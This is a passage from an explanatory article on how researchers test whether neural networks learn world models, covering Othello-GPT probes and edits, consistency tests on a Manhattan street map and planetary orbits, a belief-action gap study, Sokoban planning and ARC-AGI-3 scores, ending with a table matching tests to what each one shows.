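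The extra layer left room for doubt, because a more powerful probe might compute part of the board itself. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe could then read the board almost perfectly. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is black. No weighted sum can calculate this condition, so the first linear probe failed even though the information was there.

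A probe can fail because the researcher described the state differently from the way the network encodes it. When a probe succeeds, it shows that the network's activity contains the fact being tested, but the network may not use that fact or represent what any action would do.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, its predictions had about 0.1 errors per position, down from 2.7 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the network could not have learned the right answers by memorising games.

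Researchers later disagreed about what the network had learned. *Emergent World Representations* treats the board as a model of the game. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found that the network's calculations looked more like a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few squares and situations. The two descriptions are compatible, because enough narrow rules could produce the right board in nearly every game, and the definition of a world model used here doesn't depend on a network's internal form. But narrow rules are more likely to fail in situations that were rare in training, so the form affects where an engineer should look for mistakes.

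Changing one prediction also doesn't show that the change will last through a rollout. Chen and Liu (2026) studied this in *Compact but Moving*, using a world model of two moving objects. They edited the model's 192-number internal state once to change an object's velocity, then let the model predict 12 steps without further help. The later predictions followed the new velocity.

The edit used only four directions in the internal state, and after one step at most 14% of the change (measured by squared size) still lay in those directions. Chen and Liu could use the model's update rule to calculate where the rest had gone. A researcher who looked only in the original four directions might have concluded that the edit had disappeared, although it was still affecting the predictions.

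### Testing whether transitions are consistent

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests that need only a network's outputs, whereas probes and edits require access to its activity. The tests apply to any environment that can be described as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a fixed next state for each pairing of a state with a valid symbol.

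The door fits this description if each symbol combines an action with the camera's report after that action. If the door is unlocked, "push, open" leads to an open door and "push, closed" leaves it unlocked. If the door is locked, "push, open" is impossible. The probability of 0.9 doesn't matter, because the tests check only which sequences can happen.

A common test counts how often a network's top prediction is a possible outcome. This can be very misleading, because a model that predicts "closed" after every push on a closed door always passes, even if it ignores the lock.

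Vafa and colleagues give a more striking example with a version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. If each column holds up to 1,000 discs, only about 7 in 1,001 states have a full column, because a column can contain any number of discs from 0 to 1,000. A predictor that picks a column at random, without using the board state, therefore picks a valid move in over 99% of states. With the usual six rows, it would do so in about 86%.

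Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it gives exactly the right set of valid next symbols after every sequence. But a network can come very close to this standard without learning anything about the state, as the Connect-4 predictor shows.

Their tests use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. It implies that for any two different states in the smallest automaton for an environment, some sequence is possible from one and impossible from the other. That sequence may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest such sequence has four moves, and almost 10²⁸ sequences of 29 moves are valid from both.

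The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. For example, turning the key twice in an unlocked door leaves it unlocked, so the network should allow the same continuations as if nobody had turned the key. The score is the share of such pairs that pass.

The distinction test compares histories that end in different states. If a history ends at an unlocked door, the network should allow "push, open" next. If it ends at a locked door, the network should allow "push, open" only after someone has turned the key. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true. In both tests, a continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives every symbol in it a probability above a small threshold, such as 0.01.

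### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the start, the destination and a series of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

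| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the map. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But when two routes with the same destination led to the same intersection, it usually allowed different continuations for each.

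Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by a network's routes, using real streets wherever possible. Even for the network trained on random walks, they had to add streets that pointed the wrong way and flyovers across other streets. They then added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from these routes was much more accurate, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map.

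At each turn, with some probability, Vafa and colleagues forced a detour by replacing the network's choice with another valid turn that still left a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour per turn, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Those routes average about 40 turns in the training data, so roughly a third of them would include a detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

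The network trained on random walks coped far better, probably because its data included turns that no sensible driver would take. It also had three times as many training examples as the network trained on altered lengths, though the two networks were the same size. A model trained only on good decisions may never learn what follows a bad one.

Othello showed a similar pattern. A network trained on championship games failed both tests and produced illegal games as soon as someone forced an unexpected move. The network trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after such moves. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board accurately therefore depends on the training data, and it is strong for the network trained on random games.

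Language models were also inconsistent. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often made different judgements about which further clues could be true.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Tests of consistency cover only the environment that the network trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new question. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling objects. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

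The network had 109 million parameters and learned from simulated planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it briefly to output the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law this force is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already used these quantities to predict orbits should need few examples to learn the force. When it received 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions of the rest were poor.

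The researchers also trained the network on forces in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because, under Newton's laws, a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could determine the exact size of the force from positions alone. But unknown masses don't explain why the formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

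The same method tested what networks trained on Othello carried over to new tasks. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 when it had first been trained on 20 million games and 0.71 when it had not. By this measure, learning to play had not taught it to treat games that reach the same board as equivalent.

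When researchers trained another type of network to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with the right legal moves. It kept the differences between states that affected the next move and lost many of the others. Value-equivalent models similarly keep the differences that matter for a goal, which is efficient as long as the task stays the same.

### A reply with a shorter memory

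*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. The original network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so neighbouring bins started out no more related than any other two. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these symbols with an R² of only 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating a distance.

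Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors then built up quickly in a long rollout, so they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With these changes, the network predicted orbits better than one using bins.

When the network could see 100 past positions, it still didn't behave like a Newtonian model. A linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the network could see just two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

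Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the acceleration a. A network that receives only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse reliably, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration. With 100 positions it can fit the ellipse, and this gives better long-range predictions because errors in individual positions tend to cancel out.

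Changing the input and shortening the memory produced a transformer that encodes Newton's force, so the original failure was not a general limit on transformers. That network predicted less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, which shows that accurate prediction doesn't determine which model a network has learned.

It is not known whether the new network would pass the original test, because Liu and colleagues probed it for the force but did not train it on new tasks that depend on the force. Their problem was also easier because every orbit had the same strength of gravity, so the force depended only on position. In the earlier study the masses varied, and a network had to infer the strength of gravity from the motion.

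The difference between the two models would matter most if something intervened, such as a collision that suddenly changed a planet's velocity. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time, while a two-position model would need only two new observations to adjust. Neither study tested this, and neither network had actions to choose.

### Readable states and poor actions

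An agent can fail even when its internal activity contains the facts it needs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). In a nine-by-nine grid, the model had to collect a key and go through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The data covered 3,194 decisions.

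Before the model began to reason, linear probes read whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy, on states that the probes had not trained on. The agent nevertheless often chose actions that did not fit this information. To measure how often and how badly, Okcu and colleagues combined the state that the probes read with a value function that they inferred from the model's own choices. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under both:

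gap = max over a′ of E[V(next state after a′)] − E[V(next state after a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, and E is the average over the states the probes consider possible.

Suppose the robot's push has failed, it has two actions left, and a probe of its activity reads the correct 10/11 probability that the door is locked. Turning the key is worth 0.82 and pushing again is worth 0.09. The robot's gap is 0 if it turns the key. If it pushes again, the gap is 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73, because its activity contains the information that should have led it to turn the key.

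The average gap was 0.467 when the language model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its actions fitted the decoded state better with reasoning. But reasoning also made the state harder to decode: the probes' accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door, and they found the agent's exact position only 13% of the time, down from 35%.

The prompt stated whether the agent had the key and showed the grid, so 100% accuracy shows only that this information had reached the model's activity. A bigger problem is that the inferred value function predicted just 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the agent's goals. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate value functions before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps harder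 to compare.

Other results don't depend on the value function. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction but then moved in that direction. In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and asked it for an action and for facts about the grid. Its preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. Most changes in its preferred action therefore did not follow from a correction about where things were.

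The written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model switched in every case where its probability for the action it eventually took was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time.

Edits to internal activity mostly failed. Adding a direction linked to a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. The successful Othello edits show that such control is sometimes possible, so the researchers may have edited the wrong part of the activity. Okcu and colleagues note that the result doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

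### Plans inside a model-free agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides stronger evidence that an agent uses an internal plan, this time in a much smaller network. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone, without being programmed to search.

Researchers trained linear probes to read, for every square of a box-pushing puzzle, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions describe routes for the agent and the boxes. The probes could read these routes before the agent made the moves, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time to compute before acting.

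The network also developed the routes in a way that resembled search, extending them step by step from the boxes and from the targets and changing parts that would not work. Bush and colleagues then edited the activity to represent a different route, and the agent often followed that route even when it was longer. The probes had therefore found something that guided the agent's behaviour.

This is direct evidence that training without a world model can produce planning, which the procedure for extracting probabilities from an agent's choices does not establish. To find routes for boxes, a network has to represent something about the effects of pushes. But the probes decoded the network's planned movements, and Bush and colleagues did not isolate a transition function that could be applied to any action. Other agents may also not develop plans in the same form, because this network's design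 suited the task. Its activity had the same grid layout as the puzzle, and it repeated its calculation several times before each move.

### Games without instructions

These experiments examine what a system learned during training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, instead tests whether an agent can work out new rules by acting. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent explores, builds a model that predicts what will happen, identifies a goal, and plans.

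Because the agent chooses its own actions, its data don't have the confounding that affects records of other people's choices. The scoring also discourages blind trial and error. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

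At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, but scores rose within months. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.26% | not reported |
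| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the setup also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. An agent that forgets why an earlier action failed can look as if it can't learn the rules, so a low score in the standard setup may reflect a lack of memory rather than an inability to learn how states change.

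ARC Prize also examined how GPT-6 Astra played. The model wrote each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Together, the written rules and efficient play are good evidence that the model learned how each game's state changes. This is a clear advance on the agents that did worse when they could consult an exact simulator.

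An explicit world model can make up for much of the difference between models. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The system checks the program against every transition it has seen and repairs any mismatch. It also counts the effects of each action on each type of object, so that it can try actions whose results are rare or inconsistent. Suppose the robot found that pushes on closed doors only sometimes work. In a game without chance, that would suggest that its state omits something, such as a lock.

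The system raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 1.5% to 78.4%. Without the counts to guide exploration, the score was about 20 points lower. The result shows that the surrounding software can guide the language model through building and testing world models, which it didn't do well by itself. Such software calls for caution, though, because The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had designed its software and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

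High scores can also come partly from practice on similar games. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove it.

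### Choosing a test

An engineer can choose a test based on what the system will have to do. A classifier that reports whether a door is locked may need only a probe and an ordinary accuracy test. A robot that plans with its own predictions should also be tested on detours, new goals and actions that are rare in its recorded data.

| Question | Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
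| Does the network contain the state? | Train a probe, and compare it with one on an untrained network | An observer can read the state from the activity | Whether the network uses it, or represents what actions would do |
| Does the network use the state? | Edit the activity and check the outputs | The edited activity affects predictions or actions | Whether the change carries through a long rollout |
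| Are its transitions consistent? | Compare continuations after histories that reach the same state and different states | The network tracks one coherent set of states | Whether its probabilities are right, and whether it can apply the states to a new task |
| Can it recover from the unexpected? | Force detours | It can continue from states that its own choices would rarely reach | How it does so |
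| Does its knowledge transfer? | Train it briefly on a new task that depends on the same state | It generalises according to that state | Whether it would also transfer to other tasks |
| Do its actions fit what it represents? | Measure the belief-action gap | The action suits the decoded state and the inferred values | Whether the state and the inferred values are correct |
| Does it plan internally? | Probe for future moves, then edit the plan | An internal plan guides its actions | Whether it can predict the effect of any action, including ones outside the plan |
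| Can it learn new rules by acting? | Give it unfamiliar games without instructions, and count its actions | It can learn enough about a new environment to reach goals efficiently | How much comes from the model, its memory or practice on similar games, and how it would handle chance and irreversible actions |
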